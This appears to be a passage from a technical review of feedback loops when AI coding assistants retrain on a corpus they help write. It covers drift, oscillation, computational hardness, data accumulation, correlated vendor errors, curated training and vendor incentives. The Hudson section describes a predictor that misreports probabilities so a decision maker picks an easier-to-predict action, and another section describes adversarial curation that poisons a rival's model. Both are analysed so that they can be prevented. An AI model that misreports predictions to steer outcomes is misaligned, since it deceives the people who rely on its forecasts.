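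### Copying drifts and over-reaction oscillates

Piliouras and Yu's model assumes that outcomes always move against the predictions, as when drivers crowd onto a road that an app predicts will be fast. This is the model's weakest assumption when applied to a shared corpus, because a corpus that absorbs the assistants' suggestions moves toward their predictions.

The difference is easiest to see for one measure of the corpus, such as library A's share of download calls. Let g be the change in A's share of new code per unit change in the models. If vendors fit the latest code exactly, each round multiplies a small deviation from the stable point by g. Successive deviations are 10, 5, 2.5 with g = 0.5; 10, −5, 2.5 with g = −0.5; and 10, −15, 22.5 with g = −1.5. Oscillation that doesn't die out requires g to be −1 or lower, which means programmers must change their behavior at least as much as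 the models change, and in the opposite direction.

Copying can't produce such a cycle, however strong it is. Suppose A's share of new code never falls when the assistants propose A more often. If one round of retraining raises the share, the assistants then propose A more often, so the next round raises the share again or leaves it unchanged. The share can't exceed 100%, so it must level off.

A library's share may level off far from where it began. Suppose people choose libraries A and B equally often, and assistants write 60% of new calls. The assistants exaggerate the majority by squaring the odds, so if A has 60% of the corpus, they propose it 69% of the time. An exactly even split would then persist, but g is 1.2 there, so any small lead grows. If A starts at 51%, its share is 56% after ten rounds and 70% after twenty, and it ends at 72.4%. If A starts at 49%, it ends at 27.6%. A small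 chance lead at the start decides which library wins, and A's share never reverses direction along the way.

This argument assumes that the vendors train on the same corpus. Two vendors that each learned only from the other's output would swap styles every round, although the swings would fade if people wrote part of the training text.

It also assumes that vendors fit existing data rather than extrapolate trends. Laboratory markets, in which people forecast a price that depends on their own forecasts, show why this matters. *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024) describes the typical result. Prices settle quickly when high forecasts lower the price, as with farmers who plant more when they expect to earn more. When high forecasts raise the price, as in an asset market, bubbles and crashes persist. The sign of the feedback alone would suggest the opposite. *Can Generative AI agents behave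 like humans?* (2025) finds the same contrast and reports that people follow trends when high forecasts raise the price.

A vendor could create the same problem by training for the corpus it expects next year. With g = 0.9, plain retraining shrinks deviations by a tenth each round, but they oscillate and grow if the vendor adds 1.2 times the latest change to each forecast.

### Do writers react against assistants?

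The best evidence of people reacting against AI output comes from academic prose. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) counted words in the abstracts of almost 1.3 million arXiv preprints from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and several similar words became much more common after the release of ChatGPT. Their use began to fall in April 2024, just after researchers identified them as signs of AI writing. The use of "significant", another word that ChatGPT favors, kept rising.

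Others had attributed the fall to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Geng and Trotta argue that a new model would have caused a later drop, and that authors had started to avoid words with a bad reputation. "Significant" was already common and raised less suspicion. Authors were probably still using assistants but choosing or editing the output differently. Geng and Trotta also asked GPT-4o mini to revise abstracts without using four of the suspect words, which became less frequent but didn't disappear.

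*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) tracked such words over a longer period, in the full text of 14,262 papers from a large conference on human-computer interaction. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| underscore | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

"Delve" was almost as common in papers that never mentioned language models as in those that did, so papers quoting the models don't fully explain its rise in 2024. The later fall is harder to interpret, because vendors had replaced their models several times by 2026 and the newer assistants may have used the word less.

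Even if authors caused the whole fall in "delve", they didn't over-react enough to sustain a cycle, because the word only returned to roughly its old frequency. For the cycle to last, authors would have had to push it well below that level, and models trained on their papers would then have had to avoid it until authors brought it back. One rise and one fall could also be a single correction.

The two words also suggest that feedback is positive for some features and negative for others. Writers can resist a conspicuous word while less noticeable habits spread. For example, Geng and Trotta found that "is" and "are" kept becoming rarer in abstracts, which they attribute to the subtle, growing influence of language models. For features that readers don't notice, copying is the better first assumption, so drift is a more likely problem than oscillation.

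### Finding a stable point can be intractable

When feedback is too strong for plain retraining to reach a stable model, no other method is likely to find one efficiently in every case. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is just above 1. Here ρ measures the strength of feedback and, for a single vendor, is the contraction constant K.

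PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. A standard picture is a huge network of one-way paths that never branch or merge. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of any path. The given path must end, but following it step by step could take exponentially long. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is another example of a PPAD-complete problem. Nobody knows an efficient method for these problems, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

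The result holds even for squared error and data that respond linearly to the model. The value of ρ at which the problem becomes hard depends on the accuracy required. If the vendor accepts an error of ε, measured by how far the model is from satisfying the conditions for a best fit, the problem is hard for some systems with ρ no greater than 1 + ε/0.0147, or about 1.07 for an error of 0.001. Efficient methods exist when ρ is even closer to 1, including in a narrow band just above 1 where plain retraining can fail.

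The proof turns other hard problems into retraining problems. Suppose the data follow (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), where θ is the model's list of parameters, λ is small, and T is any function that maps one such list to another. The data are then almost a copy of the model, with a slight pull towards T(θ). A stable model is one that T leaves unchanged, and finding one is hard in general, so reaction against predictions is not the only source of difficulty. The problem is easy with one parameter, because a vendor can keep halving the range that contains the answer, but it becomes hard when many parameters affect each other.

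These are worst cases, and an actual corpus may be much easier to handle. But competition doesn't remove the worst cases, because a single-vendor market is a special case of a market with several vendors.

### Retraining on all the data so far

A simpler remedy for oscillation is to keep the old data. In the example with the jump at one half, suppose that the vendor starts at 0 and fits each new model to everything it has collected. The data are 1 when the model is at or below one half, and 0 when it is above. The models then run

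0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, …

and converge to 1/2. The newest data still flip between 0 and 1 every round, but each round adds less to the total, so the model hardly moves. A vendor that uses only the latest data is wrong every time and has a squared error of 1. With all the data, the error approaches 0.25, the lowest that any single model can achieve here.

Farina and Perdomo use this example to introduce their general theorem. For the single measure above, accumulating data can damp feedback for any g below 1, including large negative values. If every round adds the same amount of data, round t multiplies the deviation by 1 − (1 − g)/t instead of g, and for any such g this factor eventually lies between 0 and 1.

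| Response of the corpus | Latest data only | All data so far |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified copying (g above 1) | Moves away in one direction | Moves away more slowly |
| Copying (g from 0 to 1) | Settles from one side | Settles more slowly |
| Mild reaction (g from −1 to 0) | Settles with shrinking swings | Settles |
| Over-reaction (g of −1 or less) | Keeps swinging | Settles, perhaps after large early swings |

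Accumulation also stops the earlier cycle in which programmers avoid whatever the assistants recommend and A's share alternates between 0.7 and 0.3. The two rounds average 0.5, and the model fitted to that average stays there.

With copying, the same averaging only delays the correction of deviations. With g = 0.5, cutting a deviation to a tenth takes about 32 rounds instead of 4. With g = 0.9, it takes billions of rounds instead of 22. Actual corpora grow, which gives recent code more weight and shortens the delay. Still, a vendor that keeps all its old data would correct drift from copying more slowly, and the protection against cycles wouldn't help because copying doesn't cause them. Keeping old data also helps prevent model collapse.

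*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* tests shorter memories on credit data in which rejected applicants change some of their features. Training on the last two rounds instead of one nearly halved the early shifts in loss after each release. Longer memories helped further, with diminishing gains. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no weighting of past rounds can do better than halve the factor that multiplies the error each round. The proof uses a system in which the data move in the same direction as the model, so averaging has no overshoot to cancel.

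### Why a mixture of past models is always stable

Farina and Perdomo's theorem covers every distribution map because a no-regret method's guarantee holds even against an adversary who sees each model before choosing the data. No population's reaction to a release can hurt the learner more than that adversary could.

The regret, R, is the total loss of the deployed models minus that of the best fixed model. After T rounds, the deployed models' average loss therefore exceeds the best fixed model's by R/T, which shrinks toward zero because R grows more slowly than T. If the vendor now draws one of its T past models at random for each user, the average loss over past rounds becomes the expected loss of this mixture, and the combined data from those rounds represent the data that the mixture would produce. The mixture is stable, meaning that no fixed model does noticeably better on these data.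 The rest of the proof shows that random sampling errors average out to zero.

For squared error on values between 0 and 1, with retraining on all past data, their formula bounds the gap after T rounds by (ln T + 1)/T, which is 0.29 after 12 rounds and 0.056 after 100. The best possible error in the alternating example is only 0.25, so a bound of 0.29 would guarantee little.

With several vendors, each must use a no-regret method on its own data. They don't have to know each other's models or limit their combined influence. But the stable object is a mixture of past rounds, each consisting of the models that all vendors had deployed at the time. To reproduce it, the vendors would have to draw one past round at random and all deploy their models from that round. If each drew a past model independently, they would create combinations that were never deployed together, and the theorem doesn't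 cover the resulting data.

Another version covers data that depend on the whole history of releases, such as a corpus full of old code. It applies to the sequence of models rather than to a mixture. No fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss than the sequence did on the data that appeared over the whole period.

Retraining can be stable in this sense even when the latest model fits the current data poorly. In the alternating example, the model approaches 1/2 while each round's data are all zeros or all ones, so the vendor would always want a different model for the current round. A stable model can also be inaccurate, because the definition compares the releases with fixed models only on the data that the releases actually produced. Farina and Perdomo point to cases in which a stable solution has the highest possible error on the data it produces. The standard no-regret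 guarantees they use also require convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

A follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, by Farina and Perdomo (2026), presents a method that needs fewer releases. It chooses each model to shrink the region where a solution could lie. The number of releases needed is roughly proportional to d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is the permitted gap. For high accuracy, this is close to the minimum for any method. The method suits small models, but a language model with billions of parameters would still need billions of releases.

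The follow-up also shows when a vendor can use a single model instead of the mixture. If ρ is at most 1 and the usual conditions on the loss hold, averaging the parameters of the models in a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture gives a single stable model. This works even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining can cycle forever.

### Two lenders that settle round by round

A few results concern the models that vendors deploy in each round, not averages over rounds. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) studies two competing banks. Each bank can lend widely at a high interest rate or only to people with good credit at a low rate. Customers take the cheapest loan they can get, so each bank's data depend on both banks' choices. The banks adjust the probabilities of their two options with the same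 kind of multiplicative update that Piliouras and Yu use.

Wang and colleagues prove that the probabilities themselves converge to a Nash equilibrium, apart from a few degenerate cases. If each bank earns more by differing from its rival, they normally end up with opposite policies. But banks that start with identical probabilities keep them identical, and settle on a mixture of the two options if the step size is small enough. With larger steps they can oscillate forever. If each bank earns more by matching its rival, they may end up with the same policy.

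The proof covers only two players with two options, equal step sizes and symmetric payoffs. The same update rule oscillates in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Two assistants could be in a similar position if one vendor's users copied the rival assistant's style while the other vendor's users avoided the style of theirs.

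## Why errors common to all assistants do not cancel

Models can converge on a biased result as they are retrained, and averaging across vendors does not remove a bias that all of them share. How far the models end up from what people would write unaided depends on how much of the training data assistants wrote and how similar the vendors' errors are.

### A small averaging model

An invented model tracks one feature of code, again the number of comment lines per 100 lines. In each round, a fraction a of every vendor's training set is pooled output from all the assistants, and the rest is human-written code with an average of h. Vendor j's assistant reproduces the average of its training set plus a constant error eⱼ. The mean error ē weights each vendor's error by its share of the pool. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes retraining on the same kind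 of mixture, but for whole distributions instead of one average.

If the training data now average x, the assistants produce x + ē, and the next training set averages (1 − a)h + a(x + ē). The average stops changing at

h + [a/(1 − a)] × ē

The latest round's errors contribute aē to this total, the previous round's contribute a²ē, and so on. The assistants' own output includes one more ē, which puts it at h + ē/(1 − a).

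| Assistant-written fraction a | Drift of the training data | Drift of the assistants' output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 × ē | 1.25 × ē |
| 0.5 | 1 × ē | 2 × ē |
| 0.8 | 4 × ē | 5 × ē |
| 0.9 | 9 × ē | 10 × ē |

Each round multiplies the distance from the end point by a, whatever the errors are.

Suppose people write 20 comment lines, a is 0.8, and four equally large vendors have errors of +3, +2, +2 and +1. The mean error is 2, so the training data settle at 28 lines and the assistants write between 29 and 31. With errors of +3, −3, +1 and −1, the training data would stay at 20.

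A vendor's usual accuracy check would miss most of this drift. Comparing the four assistants with each other reveals even less, because they differ by at most two lines while all of them write about ten too many. Code written before assistants existed could serve as an outside standard.

### How correlation limits the benefit of more vendors

Suppose each vendor's error is as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of s, and any two vendors' errors have a correlation of r. With n vendors of equal size, the variance of the mean error is

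s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If each vendor's error has variance s² and any two vendors' errors have correlation r, where r is zero or more, each error can be split into a part common to all vendors, with variance rs², and a part specific to that vendor, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging over n vendors divides the variance of the second part by n and leaves the first part unchanged.

With four vendors, the variance of the mean error is 0.25s² if the errors are unrelated and 0.7s² if r is 0.6. The table gives the standard deviation as a multiple of s. The 0.6 is only an illustration, since the actual correlation between vendors' errors has to be measured.

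| Number of vendors | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.77 |

If s is 2 comment lines and a is 0.8, the typical drift of the training data is 8 lines with one vendor. With four vendors, it falls to 4 lines if their errors are unrelated, but only to 6.7 if their errors are correlated. If the errors are correlated, adding more vendors cannot bring the drift below 6.2 lines.

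Unequal market shares weaken the averaging further. If one of four vendors supplies 70% of the pool and the others supply 10% each, the errors specific to each vendor cancel no better than they would with two vendors of equal size. If all the errors are expected to point the same way, averaging does not reduce that expected part.

### Common data and common objectives

Different vendors' assistants may share errors because they start from the same data. Vu and colleagues found that the overlap can extend to datasets that vendors do not exchange. For example, Google trained GLaM and PaLM on an in-house re-creation of WebText, the collection of web pages that OpenAI used for GPT-2.

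In the averaging model, two extra comment lines in the human-written part of every training set move the end point by only two lines, but a gap in the common data can do more damage. When the common sources contain little code in some programming language, every assistant may use patterns from a better-covered language instead. Each new version then adds an error to what it learned, and repeated retraining multiplies that error. Vendors' private fine-tuning data makes the assistants' errors less alike by giving each vendor errors of its own.

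Similar objectives can also produce the same error in every assistant. Suppose library A appears in two thirds of download calls and nothing in the surrounding code indicates which library comes next. An assistant that samples from its estimated probabilities proposes A two thirds of the time, which leaves the balance unchanged. One that always gives the most probable answer proposes A every time. All vendors whose assistants follow this second rule will exaggerate the same majority, even if they trained on different samples of code.

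### Data feedback loops

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives an early theory of this kind of amplification. In its setting, people label m new examples each round and the current model labels k more. The developer adds them all to the existing dataset and trains the next model on the result. Bias is measured by a chosen statistic, such as the share of images labeled "dog".

Their theorem assumes that a newly trained model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ on average, whatever the labels in that data are. This calibration error must not grow as the dataset gets larger, and the inputs must keep coming from the same distribution. Under these conditions, the bias of the model's output never moves further from the original human data than

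[(m + k)/m] × δ

The model's share of new data is a = k/(m + k), so this factor is 1/(1 − a), the same multiplier as for output in the averaging model. The theorem gives an upper limit on one model's drift, and the actual drift is lower when errors shrink or change sign.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the prediction on three tasks. When half the images in a dataset showed dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds if the model labeled 80% of new examples, and by 0.3 points if it labeled 50%. Overall accuracy meanwhile improved because the dataset was growing, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the rise in "dog" predictions.

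The second task was to label the people and objects in photographs of activities. In the activities studied, people had labeled 70% of the subjects as female, but the first model labeled 90% as female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when 80% of the data was model-labeled and 95% when half was. The theorem gives no useful limit here, because five times the initial error of 20 points would take the share past 100%.

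In the third task, GPT-2, a small language model, completed sentences. The researchers compared nucleus sampling, which picks randomly among the likelier next words, with beam search, which searches for the most probable text. Over 13 rounds with 80% model-written data, the average number of quotation marks, a rough sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam-search result exceeded the predicted limit. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone, with no guarantee that it would hold for later models.

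Amplification doesn't always make output worse. Beam search produced less toxic text than the dataset contained, and toxicity fell further over the rounds, from 14.5% of outputs to 11.5%.

### Training on what users select

People usually handle text before it becomes training data. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) point out in *Technohybridism* that people and institutions select which machine-written formulations persist. If the users of every assistant like the same kind of suggestion, this selection biases the whole pool of text in one direction, even when the models share no errors.

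Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyzed the extreme case where a model trains only on selected output of its predecessor. The model offers K candidates, and the user picks one with a probability proportional to e^r, where the reward r measures how much users like that candidate. In each round the average of e^r rises by at least

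[(K − 1)/K] × (variance of e^r) / (largest e^r)

The average therefore keeps rising as long as users like some of the model's outputs more than others. In the end, the model produces only the best-liked outputs, in the same relative proportions as in the first model. The proof assumes that the reward is fixed and bounded, that the first model already produces some of the best-liked outputs, and that each new model fits the selected data perfectly.

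A mild preference among users is enough to make one style dominant. Suppose a model writes two styles equally often and shows two candidates at a time, and users choose the first style in 60% of the cases where the candidates differ. The first style's share is 55% after one round of retraining, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty.

In code completion, the user normally sees only one suggestion and accepts or rejects it, and the tilt toward one style can be even stronger. If users accept 30% of suggestions in one style and 20% in the other, each round multiplies the odds of the first style by 1.5, raising its share from 50% to 98% in ten rounds.

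Selection can also affect features that users never considered. In one of Ferbach and colleagues' experiments, a classifier stood in for the user and favored images it could identify confidently, whatever they showed. The ten types of object in the images became increasingly unequal in number because the classifier was more confident about some types than others. Users who prefer suggestions that look finished could end up favoring particular libraries in the same way.

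Human data limit the effect. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the original data if selected output makes up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates (half for two, a quarter for four). Users' average reward still ends up higher than at the start. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If fresh human code is split evenly between the two styles in the example above, the first style's share settles at 55% when human code makes up half the training data, 68% when it makes up a fifth, and 79% when it makes up a tenth.

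Differences between users do not remove the tilt. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add random variation in taste to the same model. If this variation has the same distribution for every output, the loop still converges to the outputs with the highest underlying reward. Without human data, two equally liked styles can coexist, but any lasting extra preference for one eventually eliminates the other. When selected output is below 1/K of the training set, the loop has only one end point, and a small change in taste moves it only slightly.

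Users' preferences may also drift toward whatever the current model produces, as Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. Under this assumption, and with no human data, any output with a large enough head start in both the model and users' preferences takes over completely. In their experiment, an initial preference for airplanes led to a model that drew airplanes more than 95% of the time after 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats led to a model that drew mostly cats.

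With enough human data, retraining reaches the same end point wherever it starts, but the proof requires a great deal of human data. A calculation from the paper's formula shows that selected output must stay below about a sixth of the training set even if users barely distinguish between outputs, and below 0.3% if they favor the best over the worst by about 7 to 1. Less human data was enough in the experiments. With 90% real images, the ten classes stayed nearly equal despite much stronger preferences. With 50%, four classes that should each have made up 10% of the output ended up between 5.9% and 7.7%.

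### Selection by parties that disagree

If different assistants' users have opposite tastes, their selections partly cancel in the pool. The outcome is more complicated when two parties select in turn. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with a model's owner, who chooses what the model learns from, and the public, which chooses which outputs stay in circulation. It assumes that both have fixed preferences, that training is perfect, and that the original human data's share of the corpus shrinks toward zero.

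If some outputs are ideal for both parties, only those survive. If no output is ideal for both, the paper concludes that the owner's favorites survive and the public only chooses among them. It also proves that when the parties' sets of ideal outputs differ, such a process cannot preserve each party's separate favorites, give both parties equal influence and reach the same result from every starting point all at once.

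The owner's priority depends on how the two selections enter training. Under Ferbach and colleagues' rule with many candidates, each selection multiplies an output's weight by e^r, where r is the selecting party's reward for that output. If the next model learned from what remained after both selections, their order wouldn't matter, and the outputs with the highest total reward would survive. A compromise that is second best for both parties could then beat either one's favorite. A test with GPT-2, in which the owner wanted shorter answers than the public, is inconclusive because the answers settled at about four words, and the paper gives the owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another.

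Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, examine two models that each train on a mixture of real data and both models' output, some of it selected by users. They prove that both models settle if each training set contains enough real data, the loss is strongly convex, and the models and rewards respond smoothly. Each model's user satisfaction then differs from what training on real data alone would produce by an amount at most proportional to the synthetic share of its training data.

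Within that limit, more selection by a model's users can make the model worse by their own standard. Suppose selection directly raises a trait that users want by 1 and lowers a second trait by 3, and half of any change in one trait returns through the other vendor's model as a change in the other trait. The wanted trait then settles 0.67 below its original level. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with text and image models, but its feedback is so strong that repeated retraining would never reach the equilibrium they calculate. The two-trait example shows that the reversal can also happen when repeated retraining does settle.

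A competitor could also send people to deliberately select a rival's bad outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) shows that the effect on users' average reward depends on the covariance between genuine and hostile preferences over the model's current outputs. If the covariance is zero or positive, the average reward still never falls from one round to the next. If it is negative, the reward may fall or fluctuate, depending on how many hostile users there are and how strongly they disagree with the genuine ones.

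In Wei and Zhang's image experiments, targeted changes to a fifth of the preference data led the model to produce mostly the types of image users liked least. Random changes did less harm. Adding real images pulled the output back toward the real data but not toward what users preferred. This agrees with the averaging model, where human data lower the multiplier but do not remove each round's error.

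### What the averaging model leaves out

The averaging model assumes that each assistant adds the same error however far the corpus has moved. This assumption fails under selection between two styles, because the tilt weakens as one style takes over. The tilt adds 5 points when the styles are equally common, so the averaging model predicts that the first style will reach 70% of the training data at a = 0.8 and 95% at a = 0.9. It actually reaches 68% and 79%. Nonlinear learning can also make the errors worse. For example, the assistants that square the odds in favor of the majority library turn a chance lead into a lasting one.

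Suppose a training set is 80% assistant output and a vendor replaces half of it with private human code. The fraction a then falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If all vendors do this, the multiplier for the training data drops from 4 to 0.67. Vendors' private logs give less protection than this suggests, because they contain code that rival assistants wrote. Private data also differ between vendors, and Vu and colleagues include this difference in their own linear model.

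Tests and corrections can matter even more. Code that doesn't compile or fails its tests often never reaches a public repository, and programmers repair other mistakes by hand. Suppose these checks remove a fraction c of the assistants' deviation from the human average before publication. The multiplier for the training data becomes

a(1 − c) / [1 − a(1 − c)]

At a = 0.8, removing a fifth of the deviation lowers the multiplier from 4 to 1.8, and removing half lowers it to 0.67. At a = 0.9, removing half lowers it from 9 to 0.8.

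c depends on the error. It is close to 1 for a call to a function that doesn't exist, and close to 0 for a harmless layout habit or a security flaw that passes every test. It may also fall over time if programmers start to see the assistants' habits as normal.

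## What vendors gain by steering the corpus or by being different

A vendor that only retrains fits its model to the corpus as it is, while one that plans ahead may accept a slightly worse fit to current code if its model will make future code easier to predict. Vendors also compete for users, and can gain them by resembling their rivals or by differing from them.

### The effect that plain retraining ignores

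Narang and colleagues write the slope of vendor i's average loss with respect to its own model as Pᵢ + Qᵢ. Pᵢ comes from the model's fit to current data, and Qᵢ comes from the way changing the model shifts the data. At a Nash equilibrium, the sum is zero for every vendor. Plain retraining brings only Pᵢ to zero, so it can stop where every vendor could still lower its average loss by changing its own model.

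In the download example, two equal vendors propose library A with probabilities θ₁ and θ₂, and A's share of new calls is m = 0.4 + 0.2θ₁ + 0.2θ₂. Vendor 1's average squared error is

(θ₁ − m)² + m(1 − m)

The first term measures how badly the model fits the code. The second measures how unpredictable the code is, and it shrinks as m moves away from one half. The two parts of the slope are P₁ = 2(θ₁ − m) and Q₁ = 0.2(1 − 2θ₁). When both models are at two thirds, P₁ is 0 and Q₁ is −0.067, so vendor 1 could lower its error by proposing A more often. When both are at 0.75, P₁ is 0.1 and Q₁ is −0.1, so the two parts cancel and neither vendor gains by changing how often its model proposes A.

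Most of the benefit of steering goes to the rival. If vendor 1 plans and vendor 2 keeps proposing A at a rate of two thirds, vendor 1 does best by proposing A at a rate of 0.722. Its error falls from 0.2222 to 0.2204, but vendor 2's falls to 0.2185, twice the improvement, because vendor 2 gets the more predictable code without proposing A more often than the code warrants.

The incentive to steer also weakens as more vendors share the market. If four equal vendors all plan, each proposes A 70% of the time instead of 75%. With ten, the figure falls to 68%. In this example, a competitive market comes close to the stable equilibrium even if every vendor plans.

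### When planning vendors can find an equilibrium

Narang and colleagues can guarantee that planning vendors reach a Nash equilibrium only if the game is strongly monotone. Let g(θ) be the list of all the vendors' slopes when their models are θ. The game is strongly monotone if, for some c above zero and any two lists of models θ and θ′,

(g(θ) − g(θ′)) · (θ − θ′) ≥ c × ‖θ − θ′‖²

This condition is the game equivalent of strong convexity in a loss function. It ensures that there is only one Nash equilibrium and that vendors approach it when each takes small gradient steps to reduce its own loss.

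Their theorem gives two conditions that together make a game strongly monotone. First, the contraction constant K must be below one half, whereas retraining is sure to settle whenever K is below 1. Second, the inequality above must hold with c equal to zero for the game in which each vendor keeps scoring one fixed model and changes only what it deploys. The download example meets both conditions, since K is 0.4 and Q₁ depends only on the model that vendor 1 scores. Narang and colleagues stress that such games are usually not monotone, so vendors may find that retraining is sure to settle but planning is not.

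Learning how the data respond also takes many rounds. A vendor that observes only its own loss needs a number of rounds proportional to d²/ε², where d is the number of parameters and ε is the permitted squared distance from equilibrium. If the data respond linearly, vendors can reduce this to about d/ε by adding random noise to their deployed models and using the resulting data to estimate how strongly each model affects the data. Even d/ε rounds would require far too many releases for a large language model, but steering a single feature, such as how often an assistant proposes one library, is much more feasible.

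Vendors could instead fit a statistical model of how the data respond and calculate the equilibrium from it. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, develop this approach and derive the statistical uncertainty of the result. If the fitted model is wrong, vendors estimate the equilibrium of a somewhat different game.

### Planning in a ride-hailing market

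Narang and colleagues compared the two equilibria in a simulation based on Uber and Lyft data from Boston. Two platforms set prices at eleven locations, and each platform's demand depended on both platforms' prices. The researchers assumed that a 50% price rise cuts demand by 75%, and did not measure how demand depends on prices.

Each equilibrium's price of anarchy is the ratio of the platforms' total cost at that equilibrium to their total cost under the best joint choice. Cost is negative revenue plus a small penalty on price changes, so a ratio closer to 1 is better. The ratio was 0.899 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.829 at the stable one. The platforms therefore lost about 10% of the best joint result when they planned separately and about 17% when they only retrained.

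A platform that planned for feedback did better against a rival that ignored all feedback than against another planner. When both platforms accounted for their own effect on demand but ignored their rival's, each earned less than it would have at the Nash equilibrium. Full planning led to higher prices, fewer rides and more revenue in most locations.

This measure of efficiency adds up only the platforms' costs and leaves out passengers. The same omission matters for a shared corpus, where adding up only the vendors' errors leaves out programmers. In the download example, the two vendors' total error is lowest when both always propose A, which is also when they distort programmers' choices the most. How the two equilibria compare in general is an open question.

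### Rewarding vendors only for beating each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows how competition can remove the incentive to steer. A decision maker asks predictors what would happen under each available action, then takes the action that looks best. If there is only one predictor, it can gain by lying. Suppose action 1 succeeds half the time and action 2 a quarter of the time, and the predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Honest predictions lead to action 1 and an expected score of −0.69. If the predictor claims that action 1 succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker takes action 2 and never tests the claim. The outcome of action 2 is easier to predict, so the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56.

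Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and reward each one with its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. Switching to a more predictable action then raises every predictor's accuracy score equally, so none of them benefits. The decision maker judges each action by the most favorable prediction about it. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and all predictors are honest about it, though they have no strict incentive to be honest about the other actions. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this.

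In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained neural networks to predict outcomes for a decision maker and let them learn from their influence on the decision. Networks trained with ordinary scores became the most accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy over all actions rose early and then fell sharply. With zero-sum scores, accuracy over all actions kept improving, and the decision maker got better results.

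Relative scoring works in the download example too. If each vendor cares only about its error minus its rival's, the term m(1 − m) cancels, and vendor 1 minimizes

(θ₁ − m)² − (θ₂ − m)²

Both vendors then end at two thirds, exactly where plain retraining takes them.

The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Without that assumption, a vendor can again have an incentive to steer the corpus, this time to hurt its rival. In the example, suppose vendor 2 always proposes A 90% of the time. Vendor 1 would fit the corpus by proposing A 72.5% of the time. To beat vendor 2 by the widest margin, though, it would propose A 66.7% of the time, which lowers A's share of the code to 71.3% and increases vendor 2's error.

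A market for assistants doesn't meet Hudson's conditions. Vendors have different private logs, so they don't know the same things. An assistant also writes part of the code, whereas Hudson's predictors affect the outcome only through the decision maker's choice. And vendors earn money from use, which can grow for all of them at once, so their rewards are not zero-sum. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, and commercial rivalry doesn't replace a designed scoring rule.

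### When users compete with each other

Vendors may want their tools to differ from rivals' tools because users want their own work to differ from their competitors'. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models people who use AI tools to produce competing content, such as advertisements or stories. In the model, a piece of content is worth less to its producer when others produce the same thing. Users can make a tool's output more or less varied, but they can't change which answers the tool ranks above others.

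Suppose two producers choose between a type of content worth 3 and a type worth 2, and split the value if they choose the same type. Without competition, both would always make the more valuable type. With competition, each makes it 80% of the time at equilibrium, but the total value produced would be highest if each made it 60% of the time. Producers don't diversify enough because part of what they earn from the more valuable type comes at the other producer's expense.

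Raghavan proves that this pattern holds in general. Output becomes more varied as the number of producers or the penalty for duplication increases, but never more varied than is best for society. The total value at equilibrium is at least half the maximum.

Competition also changes which tool is best. Raghavan had six small language models play a version of the word game Scattergories in which players who gave the same valid answer split the point. A lone player did better with Llama 3.1, which gave valid answers 92% of the time, than with Phi 3.5, which did so 68% of the time. With enough players, Phi 3.5 earned more per player. Both models gave more varied answers at higher randomness settings, but much of Llama's extra variety consisted of wrong answers. A vendor can therefore win users with a tool that looks worse on a benchmark if its good answers differ from those of other tools.

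This reward for difference depends on users being worse off when they produce the same thing. In Raghavan's counterexample, teachers who use AI to write homework problems have no reason to avoid similar problems until somebody publishes the solutions. Raghavan leaves out markets where people gain by making the same choice. Much of programming is probably such a market, since a widely used library is easier to maintain and get help with. Competition among users therefore discourages sameness less in code than in marketing or fiction. It might matter more if a library that every assistant proposes attracts attackers.

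### When platforms choose among the same models

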